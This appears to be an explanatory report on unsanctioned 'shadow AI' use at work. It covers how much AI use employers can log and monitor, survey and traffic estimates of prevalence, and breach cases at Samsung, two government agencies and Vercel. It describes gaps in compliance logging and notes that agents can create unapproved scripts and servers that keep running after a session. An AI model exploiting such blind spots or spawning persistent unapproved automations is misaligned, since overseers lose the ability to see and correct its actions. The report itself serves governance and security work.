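# Unsanctioned use of AI tools at work and the gap it leaves in oversight

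## What unsanctioned AI use is and what oversight coverage means

Unsanctioned AI use is the use of an AI tool, account or agent for work without the employer's approval. Security agencies and software vendors mostly call it shadow AI, after shadow IT, the older term for hardware, software or services that staff use without the IT department's approval. Much of the concern is about confidential data. But an organisation also needs records to check how its staff use AI, or what AI systems do on their behalf, and when the use is unsanctioned, someone outside the organisation tends to hold those records. Oversight coverage is the share of all AI use for work that the employer logs and can monitor.

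Suppose an analyst at an insurance company has to summarise a long client file by the afternoon. She pastes it into ChatGPT through her personal account, using the browser on her work laptop, and copies parts of the answer into her report. Her employer has the finished report and a record of when she opened the file in the document system. If the laptop's traffic goes through a company proxy (a server that forwards and logs web requests), the employer also has a record of the time and the site's address. Data loss prevention software, which scans for sensitive material leaving the company, may have raised an alert. But the employer doesn't have the prompt or the answer, and cannot tell which model the analyst used, which sentences of the report came from it, or whether she checked them against the file.

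A record of the conversation exists, at least for a while. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. A "temporary chat" never appears in the history unless the user saves it, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. The provider holds the record and the analyst controls it, so the employer's most practical way to see it is to ask her.

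If she had instead pasted the same file into a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace that her employer runs, the employer could have retrieved her messages as append-only log entries, including messages from chats she had locked with a PIN, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. OpenAI keeps these logs for only 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously.

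### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Official definitions of shadow AI mix two questions: whether the employer approved the use, and whether the employer can see it. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* defines it by approval, as the use of AI tools for work "outside of an official policy or approved approach". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats shadow AI as a form of shadow IT, which its *Shadow IT* defines by whether the organisation knows about it, as "unknown assets" used for business purposes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* combines the two, describing use without "formal approval, governance, or visibility". The distinction matters to anyone measuring oversight, because an employer may approve a use but still be unable to see it.

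The simplest case is a tool that nobody approved. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure, who named ChatGPT most often, followed by Claude for coding and Gemini for research. AI features inside software that the employer already owns can also count as unsanctioned. Interviewees complained that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on" in products that had passed review without them. A product's approval does not obviously cover features added later, so those features are unapproved until someone assesses them.

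A worker can also reach an approved tool by an unapproved route. The analyst does this if her company has a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace but she signs in to her own account out of habit. The screen looks much the same, but the employer's compliance logs cover only the workspace. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* explains that the company also handles data from managed workspaces differently from data in personal accounts. Similar product names make this kind of mistake easy. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* reminds civil servants that Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise product, while Microsoft Copilot is a public web tool for individuals. Someone who uses the wrong one may sincerely believe that she is following the policy.

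Approved use can also go unrecorded, through no fault of the worker, when the monitoring system does not cover it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells employers access to a compliance interface much like OpenAI's. For a time, the interface did not cover sessions in Claude Code, a coding agent, or Cowork, an agent for office work. When Anthropic added them, it wrote in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the change "closes a gap", but that coverage still excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions that run on the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* notes that the interface does not provide prompts and responses from the developer platform generally. Employers can fill these gaps by setting up their own logs.

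AI use is unsanctioned when someone uses an unapproved tool or reaches a tool through an unapproved route. Approved use that monitoring can't reach is still sanctioned, but all three lower oversight coverage. They need different remedies because an employer can close a logging gap in an approved product by engineering alone, whereas the use of a personal account involves a person's choice.

Using approved tools for purposes that nobody has assessed does not fit neatly into any of these cases. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues about staff who did this using "approved technology with data they have approved access to", and another worried that AI analysis could reveal what a colleague earns without breaking any access rule. The study counts this as shadow AI, but it does not reduce coverage if the tool and the account are approved and the conversation is in the log. The employer's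 failure to assess the recorded use is a separate problem.

### Approving, logging, monitoring and blocking

People often speak of four things employers do about AI tools as if they were one. Approving a tool means deciding that staff may use it, usually for certain data and purposes. Logging means storing a record of what a person or an AI system did. Monitoring means having a person or a program review logs or live activity and flag what looks wrong. Blocking means stopping the connection or the software from working on devices and networks the employer controls.

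None of these guarantees another. A company can approve an agent and keep no log of it, or keep logs for years that nobody reads. Logs also differ in detail. The export described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* covers the past 180 days and gives each chat's identifier but not its title or content, so a reviewer can tell that a conversation took place but not what it was about. For agents, the useful details are different. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the events available to customers include each tool call, each file the agent read or modified, and whether a person or an automatic setting approved the action.

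An employer that blocks a tool on its laptops can no longer see which staff keep using it elsewhere. Several of the Australian operators had therefore chosen to monitor unapproved tools without blocking them; "our preference is not to block, it's to monitor", one interviewee said. Another pointed out that once use moves to personal devices "we can't see it at all". Only one of the 27 organisations reported no observed unsanctioned use, which it credited to early and comprehensive blocking. That may be right, but it could also have observed none because staff had switched to their phones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (September 2026), the NCSC's position is that organisations cannot hope to block every AI tool and should aim to reduce unsanctioned use, not eliminate it.

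### Oversight coverage as a fraction

The definition of oversight coverage is a simple ratio:

oversight coverage = (AI use for work that the employer logs and can monitor) ÷ (all AI use for work)

The denominator includes all AI use at work, whether the tool is approved or unapproved, the account is company or personal, and the device is an office laptop or a private phone. The numerator includes only use that a monitor could judge, which takes more than a trace that the use happened. In the analyst's case, the proxy logged a visit to ChatGPT, but no monitor could judge the conversation from that entry, so her session counts only in the denominator. The same is true of the use behind most upload alerts. One Australian operator counted more than 1,300 data loss prevention events in a single month, which showed that there was activity but not what the models had answered.

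"Can monitor" also excludes some logged use. If an employer never downloads its ChatGPT compliance logs, by May it can no longer retrieve a conversation from March. A log in a format that no reviewer can open is little more useful.

The coverage ratio should also be reported with its unit, which can be workers, conversations, tasks or individual actions. The choice can change the ratio considerably, because a single agent session may involve hundreds of actions, while a chat involves a handful of messages.

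An employer can read the numerator off its own systems but not the denominator, which includes the use those systems missed. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture". A dashboard can give a complete account of the approved workspace without showing how much work goes on outside it. Estimates of the denominator have to come from other sources, chiefly surveys and traffic measurements, which are counts of AI use taken from network or device records.

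### Routes from a worker to a model

Whether a record exists, and who has it, depends heavily on how the worker reached the model. There are six main routes.

| Route | What the worker does | Who could hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Web chatbot | Types or pastes into a website or app | The provider and the account holder, who is the employer for a company workspace and the worker for a personal account; a company proxy may note the visit |
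| AI feature inside other software | Clicks a button in a word processor, mail program or meeting tool | The software vendor, and the employer if the vendor passes the data on |
| Browser extension | Installs an add-on that reads or rewrites web pages | The maker of the extension and the model provider behind it; a device inventory can list the extension but not what it sent |
| Coding agent | Gives a task to a program that edits files and runs commands | The provider, the employer if the agent runs under a company plan that covers it, and the worker's machine, which may keep settings and session history |
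| Programming interface (API) | Runs a script or program that calls the model directly | The provider, any intermediary that relays the call, and the program itself if its author wrote a log into it |
| Model on the worker's own machine | Downloads a model and runs it locally | Only that machine, if the software keeps a history |

The API route covers more arrangements than its single row shows. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes aggregators that resell hundreds of models through one address, and relays that offer a provider's API under an unrelated domain name. On the company network, either one appears as an encrypted connection to the intermediary, regardless of the model used. In most agents, users can switch between these routes by changing one setting. Local models generate no outside traffic, and some coding agents run entirely in the provider's cloud, leaving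 no trace of the work on the laptop.

### Why agents differ from chatbots

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent also takes actions. Canale and Soulis's working definition of an agent is software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that repeatedly turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines both meet this definition.

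Agents of this kind act with the permissions of the person who started them. If the analyst can open every client file, so can an agent on her laptop, and the file server may well log its actions under her name. The employer may then have a full record of the actions but no way to tell which were hers, whereas with a chatbot it lacks a record of the conversation. The NCSC also warned that an attacker who takes over an agent gains the data, services and privileges that it legitimately held.

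While working on a task, an agent may also write a script, schedule it to run every night, install software packages or set up a server that gives other agents access to company data. Nobody approved these either, and they can keep running after the conversation ends. Some of them call a model themselves, so they can create more unapproved software.

Canale and Soulis put this into a small model. Let X be the stock of unapproved scripts, automations and the like in a given month, and A the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees creates ρ new items a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of the stock. A fraction φ of the items are themselves agentic, and each of these creates σ further items a month. The next month's stock is then

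(1 − δ + σφ) X + ρA

As long as σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off once adoption does. If σφ is larger, the stock grows exponentially, even if no more employees take up an agent. In one illustration, raising the monthly retirement rate from 5% to 15% stops the exponential growth, and the stock settles at ten items per employee, still ten times the level without agents. The paper acknowledges that the exponential result follows from how the equation is set up, and its authors know of no measurement of σ. The model still illustrates that items must be found before they can be deliberately retired, so poor coverage today leads to a larger unrecorded stock later.

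The extent of unsanctioned agent use is less clear than the mechanism. People interviewed for the Australian study between December 2025 and April 2026 reported no such agents, and one said, "It's just chat". But most of them were senior managers, who may not see everything their staff run. Some also described administrators who "can install anything" and staff who had built their own document-search systems on top of language models. Those systems came to light only when their builders wanted to share them. A short script that calls a model is also easy to miss, because it has no installer and no entry in the software inventory. The managers' reports are therefore weak evidence that there are no unsanctioned agents.

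## Surveys and traffic measurements of how common it is

Published estimates of unsanctioned AI use range from about a fifth of workers to nearly four-fifths of AI users. Neither surveys nor traffic measurements directly capture use without the employer's approval. Some of the spread disappears when the figures are percentages of the same group, and much of the rest comes from how the questions are worded.

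### What workers report

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded it, but the University of Melbourne team that ran it kept control of the design and analysis. The workplace findings draw on more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these, 58% regularly used AI at work. Canale and Soulis cite the study's findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

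HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% of workers were not transparent about using AI or avoided revealing it, and dates the fieldwork to between November 2024 and January 2025. This description is wider than the one behind the 61% figure and should produce a higher number, so the 57% may be an average over several questions. Either way, more than half of the workers had concealed some use.

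The 44% measures policy violations, not use of unapproved tools. Pasting customer records into an approved chatbot may break a policy, but using a personal account doesn't if the company has no rules. Only two in five workers told Gillespie and colleagues that their employer had a policy on generative AI, so many workers had no specific rule to break. Use of free public tools was more common than use of employer-provided ones (70% against 42%), and some of that public use was presumably permitted.

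Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace IT services, published the lowest estimate. In December 2025 and January 2026 it surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third used AI "outside the influence and governance of the IT function". A single survey question normally yields one percentage, so the range suggests that Lenovo inferred it from other answers. Alongside the estimate, HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives two possible sources, the 22% of AI users who said their employer provided no AI tools and the 31% who said it provided no training. If Lenovo did use those answers, its estimate covers workers who lack employer-provided tools or training and misses those who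 have an approved tool but prefer another.

In April 2026, the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. The respondents worked outside IT in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% had used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it. It gives this figure once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI, though the difference may be small in this workforce. The wording is the strictest in any of these surveys because it counts only people who thought they were breaking a rule, yet the result is among the highest, perhaps partly because a single occasion was enough to count.

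BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved, and that 34% of all respondents used free versions of tools the company had approved. Many in the second group were probably accessing an approved tool in a way the company had not approved. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

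Cybernews, a security news site, surveyed American employees in August 2025 and found that 59% used unapproved AI tools at work.

In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people that is still cited, Microsoft and LinkedIn reported that 78% of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work. AI users made up 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed, so the share of all knowledge workers bringing their own tools was about 59%, well inside the range of the later surveys. Far fewer employers had bought AI accounts for their staff at the time, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026.

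Lichtenberg (2025), in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*, reported on a study by Project NANDA at MIT, which found that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. A company needs only a few such employees to be counted, so the 90% figure is compatible with almost any share of workers using these tools. If one worker in a hundred used a personal account, independently of the others, a company of 230 people would have a 90% chance of employing at least one.

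### How the wording changes the answer

The insurance analyst with the personal ChatGPT account could truthfully give these pollsters different answers. Suppose her employer has approved ChatGPT and runs a company workspace, but she has never read the policy and assumes her own account is fine. Microsoft would count her because she brings her own tool to work. BlackFog asked about tools the employer had not approved, and she might well say no because ChatGPT is approved. PagerDuty would not count her either, since she didn't believe she was breaking a rule. Her use is outside the IT department's governance, but Lenovo would also leave her out if it relied on whether the employer supplies tools.

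A worker who uses ChatGPT would probably count in all of these surveys if her employer had banned it by name. Surveys that rely on workers' knowledge of the rules therefore measure both how well employers communicate the rules and how often staff ignore them. In PagerDuty's survey, 29% of those who used AI for a work task were unsure whether they were allowed to.

Results also depend on who was surveyed. The Melbourne study covered many kinds of workers, and regular use of AI at work was 49% in advanced economies and 72% in emerging ones. PagerDuty and BlackFog surveyed staff of larger companies in a few rich countries, who are more likely to work at a screen and to have a workplace policy they could violate. Size seems to matter even among large companies. Janke reports that the 66% figure rose to 72% at organisations with 1,500 or more employees.

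People also tend to under-report what is forbidden. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being told they can't use it. Some people who hide their use from a manager will also hide it from a pollster, particularly if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. This lowers the estimates. But people who agree to answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, which would raise the estimates. None of these surveys shows which effect is larger.

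Nearly every sponsor sells something that a worried employer might buy. BlackFog sells protection against data leaving the company. PagerDuty sells the kind of product its write-up recommends, "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Lenovo sells managed workplace technology, Microsoft sells Copilot, and KPMG advises companies on AI. These interests don't make the sponsors' numbers wrong, and Lenovo published the lowest figure, but they are a reason to give most weight to the Melbourne study, where a university team controlled the questions. That study's data are now nearly two years old, however, and its question about policy breaches covers more than unsanctioned use.

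### What security companies count

Traffic measurements do not depend on workers' honesty or knowledge of the rules. A security product on a laptop, in a browser or on the network can often detect whether someone signed in to an AI service with a company account or a personal one. The measurements mostly count these accounts, and the vendors treat personal ones as a proxy for unsanctioned use.

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents by the telecoms company Verizon, used data from October 2024 to November 2025. It found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their company devices, a slightly lower share than a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices rose from 15% to 45%.

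The report's 45% figure covers regular AI use, "authorized or not". But the summary at the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that employee use of "unapproved 'shadow AI'" tripled to 45%. The summary therefore presents a measure of all regular AI use as a measure of unsanctioned use. Readers who see the claim that 45% of employees use shadow AI should check whether it comes from this summary.

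Netskope, which sells cloud security, analysed anonymised data from its customers for the year to the end of October 2025. The share of AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share who used accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. By the end of the period, 9% of users switched between both, up from 4%, so about 38% used only personal apps.

The share of users on personal apps fell from 78% to 47%, but the number of people using AI apps tripled in the average organisation over the same year, so about 1.8 times as many people were on personal apps as before. Verizon's figures also imply an increase, since regular use tripled and the share on non-corporate accounts barely moved. Company licences did not reduce the number of people working outside company accounts, at least in that year.

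Verizon's figure is 67% and Netskope's is 47%, for nearly the same months. The two companies draw on different customers and may define accounts differently. Timing could also explain part of the gap. If Netskope's share fell steadily, it averaged about 62% over the year, which is close to Verizon's figure if that is also an average for the period.

A third measurement, Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), counts conversations using data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai bought. Personal identities accounted for 47% of workplace AI conversations. Of the conversations under company email addresses, 14.4% ran on personal subscriptions, so they looked official but were outside the company's licence. That leaves about 45% of all conversations under both a company identity and a company licence, which is roughly the most that the average customer in the dataset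 could hope to retrieve through a provider's compliance logs.

Counting workers and counting conversations can give different pictures of oversight because AI use is uneven. The average user in the LayerX data had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. If a few of those heavy users work through personal accounts, oversight can miss a large share of conversations even where most workers follow the rules.

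These products miss most use on personal phones and home computers. Network tools also miss activity on company laptops once they leave the corporate network, as Canale and Soulis point out. AI features inside other software are hard to classify by account. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, citing Netskope's newer 2026 report for Europe, reports that 64% of users interact directly with AI apps and 95% use apps with AI features built in.

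Account type also does not reliably show whether an employer approved the use. The vendors' counts of unsanctioned use are too high if an employer allows personal accounts for harmless tasks, and too low if someone has a business subscription to a tool the employer has banned. The vendors' customers are also unrepresentative, because they have all bought a product that monitors for such use. They might have less of it than other employers, though Netskope found that half of its customers lacked enforceable data protection policies for generative AI apps.

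### Agents on developers' machines

Counts of accounts are a poor measure of agent use, because agents often connect through programming interfaces. The best available evidence is an inventory of what developers have installed. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a standardized connector that gives an agent access to tools and data such as a code repository, a browser or local files. It also reports that 43% ran two or more AI coding tools and 37% ran three or more.

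Snyk's scan shows that a connector is present and how it is configured, but not whether the employer approved it. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* describes these connectors as sitting "outside existing security controls", but a company could have approved a connector that its security tools never check. The sample also includes early adopters of Snyk's product for securing agents, who probably run more agents than most. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. Because agent use is so common among developers, a count of connectors mostly measures how elaborate their set-ups are.

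Snyk has also looked for agents in customer accounts by examining code repositories and related data. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that 1,004 of 3,044 accounts, or 33%, showed an agent framework, an MCP server or both. Among accounts with any detectable AI component, the share was 47%. This method misses an agent that runs on a laptop and leaves no trace in a repository. Canale and Soulis note that Snyk also estimates that security programmes detect "roughly a third" of an organisation's real AI footprint. This estimate is the nearest thing to a published figure for oversight coverage of AI components, but Snyk sells tools for finding the components those programmes miss.

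In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. Those connections could be anything from a calendar plug-in to an agent with access to a customer database. Chatterjee's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* reports that 35% of the more than 1,100 developers surveyed by the code-checking company Sonar used their AI tools through personal accounts. Together with JetBrains' 90%, these results make it hard to believe that unsanctioned agents are as rare as the managers of Australian infrastructure operators suggested, but they don't establish how common such agents are.

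### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

The table sets the main results beside one another. The shares have different bases and are not directly comparable.

| Kind | Source | What it counts | Out of | Share | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | AI use that broke the employer's policies | Employees in 47 countries | 44% | Use at employers without a policy |
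| Survey | Lenovo, 2025–26 | AI use outside IT governance | Employees of large organisations | 20–33% | Possibly, staff who have an approved tool but use others |
| Survey | PagerDuty, 2026 | Use the worker believed was not permitted | Office workers at large companies | 66% | Workers who don't know the rules |
| Survey | BlackFog, 2026 | Tools the employer had not approved | UK and US employees | 49% | Personal accounts on approved tools |
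| Survey | Cybernews, 2025 | Unapproved AI tools | US employees | 59% | Personal accounts on approved tools |
| Traffic | Verizon, 2024–25 | Non-corporate accounts | AI users on company devices | 67% | Personal devices |
| Traffic | Netskope, 2025 | Personal AI apps | AI users at its customers | 47% | Whether the employer allowed the account |
| Traffic | Akamai, 2026 | Personal identities | Workplace AI conversations | 47% | Personal devices and use outside the monitored platform |
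| Device scan | Snyk, 2026 | At least one MCP server | Developer environments | 51% | Whether anyone approved it |

Several of the shares cluster around half, but this is partly a coincidence, because the surveys mostly give a share of employees, while the traffic measurements give a share of AI users or conversations. As shares of the workforce, the figures differ widely. According to Netskope, only 15% of users in the average organisation interacted with AI apps in a given month. If 47% of those used personal apps, that is about 7% of the workforce. The same calculation with Verizon's figures gives about 30%. BlackFog, Cybernews and PagerDuty all put the share at around half of employees or more.

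Surveys show more people using AI at work than traffic data does. In BlackFog's survey 86% of employees used AI tools for work at least weekly, and in Lenovo's about 70% did, but Akamai saw fewer than 20% of employees using AI in a given week. Phones, home computers and AI built into other software account for some of the difference, since workers may count them and the monitoring products mostly do not. Commercial polls of office staff at big companies also leave out much of the workforce. The Melbourne study, which had the broadest sample, found only about a third of employees using AI at least weekly, which is closer to the traffic data than to the other surveys, though AI use has grown a great deal since then. Netskope's own figures, 15% of users a month in 2025 and 64% in Europe in the newer report, are also hard to reconcile. Even if the first figure had tripled again, it would have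 reached only 45%, so the two reports probably count different populations.

At a typical large employer in 2026, between about a tenth and half of all staff use AI tools without approval, and the evidence does not support a narrower estimate. The lower figure is based on what company systems can detect, and the upper on what workers tell pollsters. Among people who use AI at work, somewhere between two-fifths and two-thirds do at least some of it outside company accounts, and this estimate is better established.

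Surveys and traffic measurements agree more closely on which tools are involved. At Akamai's customers, more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations took place under personal identities, compared with under 10% for Microsoft 365 Copilot and under 2% for Gemini Enterprise. In Sonar's survey of developers, 52% of ChatGPT users were on a personal account, compared with 17% of GitHub Copilot users. People tend to bring the tools they already have at home to work. In PagerDuty's survey, 89% of those who used AI for their jobs had first used it outside work.

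The surveys and traffic measurements also indicate that unsanctioned use continues after an employer supplies an approved tool. Employers had chosen or supplied a tool for the 34% who told BlackFog that they used free versions of approved tools, the 9% at Netskope's customers who moved between personal and managed accounts, and the people who used company email addresses for personal subscriptions.

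### Managers who tolerate it and executives who do it

Managers often know about this use. Among the Cybernews respondents who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager supported it and another 16% said the manager did not care. BlackFog found less tolerance, with 21% of employees believing that their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. The results are not directly comparable, because BlackFog asked all respondents about their employer, while Cybernews asked only users of unapproved tools about their direct manager. A manager who is glad of a quick report may tolerate what the company would not. Both findings are second-hand and come from workers, who have some motive to believe their boss is on their side.

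By contrast, Janke reports that in PagerDuty's survey, 53% of employees who had used AI outside company policy received informal feedback or guidance, and 48% faced formal consequences, such as warnings or disciplinary action. If two-thirds of office workers have broken the policy, that means nearly a third of all office staff at these companies have faced formal consequences over AI. That seems too high for a practice that is widely tolerated and mostly hidden, according to other surveys. Respondents may have counted a reminder from the IT department as a formal warning.

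Senior people appear to be among the heaviest users. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved AI tools, compared with 59% of employees overall. Executives usually make up a small part of such samples, so the exact figure is uncertain, but BlackFog found a similar pattern in attitudes. In its survey, 69% of respondents at president or C-suite level and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% in administrative roles.

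In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of office workers believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to everyone else, and 78% of senior leaders agreed. This makes the line between approved and unapproved use less clear than survey results suggest. An executive may feel entitled to approve her own tools, and a worker whose manager encourages him to use ChatGPT may tell a pollster that his employer allows it. Neither person's conversations with the AI reach the company's logs.

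## Incident reports and breach studies

Some AI use that employers never logged has become public, usually because confidential data left the organisation. Four cases at organisations that do not build frontier AI are documented well enough to trace what staff entered or connected and how the use was discovered.

### Samsung's ban and its reversal

According to Fortune (2023), Korean media reported in March 2023 that a Samsung engineer had uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT, released four months earlier, for help with a faulty database. TweakTown described two more uploads, one of code that an employee wanted optimised and one of a recording of an internal meeting to turn into minutes. These were ordinary office tasks, like the insurance analyst's summary.

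Samsung acknowledged the source code leak in an internal memo that Bloomberg saw. According to Bloomberg's report in The Japan Times (2023), the company worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers, and that other users might see it. In a staff survey that April, 65% of respondents had called AI tools a security risk. The memo banned ChatGPT and similar tools in the division that makes smartphones and home appliances (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Samsung called the ban temporary but threatened to dismiss staff who misused the tools (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*).

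SamMobile reports that earlier leaks occurred in the semiconductor division, while the memo went to a different part of the company. The ban also came after the uploads, so the best-known case of unsanctioned AI use may not strictly have been unsanctioned. The engineers may have broken confidentiality rules without breaking any rule about ChatGPT.

For a time, Samsung's staff were mostly limited to Gauss, the company's own model. Samsung then let some departments use ChatGPT under separate security procedures. On 12 June 2026 the smartphone and appliance division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff, according to TechBriefly (2026), and the chip division, which already had Claude, added ChatGPT the same day. Nine days later OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that ChatGPT Enterprise and the Codex agent would go to all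 of Samsung Electronics' employees in Korea and to the smartphone and appliance division worldwide.

In just over three years, Samsung had replaced its temporary ban with one of OpenAI's largest corporate deployments. Samsung can now retrieve conversations from its own workspace, which it could not do with personal accounts in 2023. But one cannot tell from the ban or its reversal how many employees kept using ChatGPT on their phones in between.

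### Uploads at two government agencies

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority is an Australian state agency that helps communities recover from disasters. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, one of its contractors uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet about applicants to a housing programme for flood-hit areas. The file had more than 12,000 rows and contained personal information on 2,031 people, according to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The information included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information.

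*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) covers a parliamentary hearing almost a year later, where more detail came out. The contractor had downloaded the file from the authority's Salesforce system and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account. Internal IT monitoring detected the file, but the authority had to find out what was in it. The contractor first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several times for the right ones. Forensic specialists then worked out whose information those files contained.

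The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, received formal notice on 7 July, nearly four months after the upload. The authority told the public in early October, more than six months after the upload, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). Saffin told the hearing that it had taken that long to establish which files were involved, and that she did not find this satisfactory.

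The authority's monitoring caught the upload, but the authority had no access to the account, so it depended on the person under investigation for the evidence. It has since added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools, limited manual downloads from its core systems, and expanded staff training. It has found no evidence that anyone else obtained the data.

In the summer of 2025, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Madhu Gottumukkala, put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT. CISA helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Sakellariadis reported the uploads for Politico in January 2026, in *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The uploads had set off several automated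 security warnings.

According to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2026), Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, and CISA confirmed that it had granted "short-term and limited" access. It is unclear whether that permission covered these documents. Grassley asked CISA for copies of them and for the findings of the department's internal review. He also asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the documents.

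The department later moved Gottumukkala to another post. Nickel, Miller and Sakellariadis, in *Acting head of the nation’s cyber agency reassigned*, place the move in the context of months of instability at CISA, so it would be a mistake to read it as a penalty for the uploads. Most office workers in PagerDuty's survey believed that leaders followed different AI rules, and CISA had made an exception for its own head. The security software raised alerts automatically, but the public learned of them about six months later, and only because officials talked to a reporter.

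### The AI tool that let attackers into Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, was breached in 2026 after at least one employee signed up for an AI office suite from a small company called Context.ai. The breach did not require anyone to paste confidential information into a chatbot. The suite's agents could build documents and take actions in a user's other applications. To allow this, the employee signed in with a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). A service with such permissions holds an OAuth token, a digital key that lets it act in someone's account without the password.

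In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the product down. On 19 April, about three to seven weeks after the intrusion, it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

By then someone had used a stolen token to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then moved into the employee's Vercel account and internal systems, and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that often hold passwords and access keys. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a seller using the name of a known hacking group offered stolen data for $2 million, though an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor.

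Vercel brought in outside investigators, told the affected customers to replace their credentials and made new variables sensitive by default. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

Vercel has described Context.ai as a third-party tool that an employee used, which doesn't establish whether anyone had approved it. Approval seems unlikely, since Vercel was not a Context.ai customer and the suite was a self-service consumer product. But Vercel's Google settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. The grant also left a record, and Vercel published the app's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could check whether their own staff had connected it.

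Software that scans uploads for confidential material probably would not have raised an alert here. The danger came from a permission that stayed active after the session in which the employee granted it. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told The Hacker News that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique". Attackers have stolen tokens from ordinary software vendors in the same way. AI agents are most useful when they can act in a person's mail, files and calendar, so their makers ask for broad permissions, which makes the problem worse.

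### IBM's study of breached organisations

Individual cases cannot show how common such incidents are. The main attempt to count them is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

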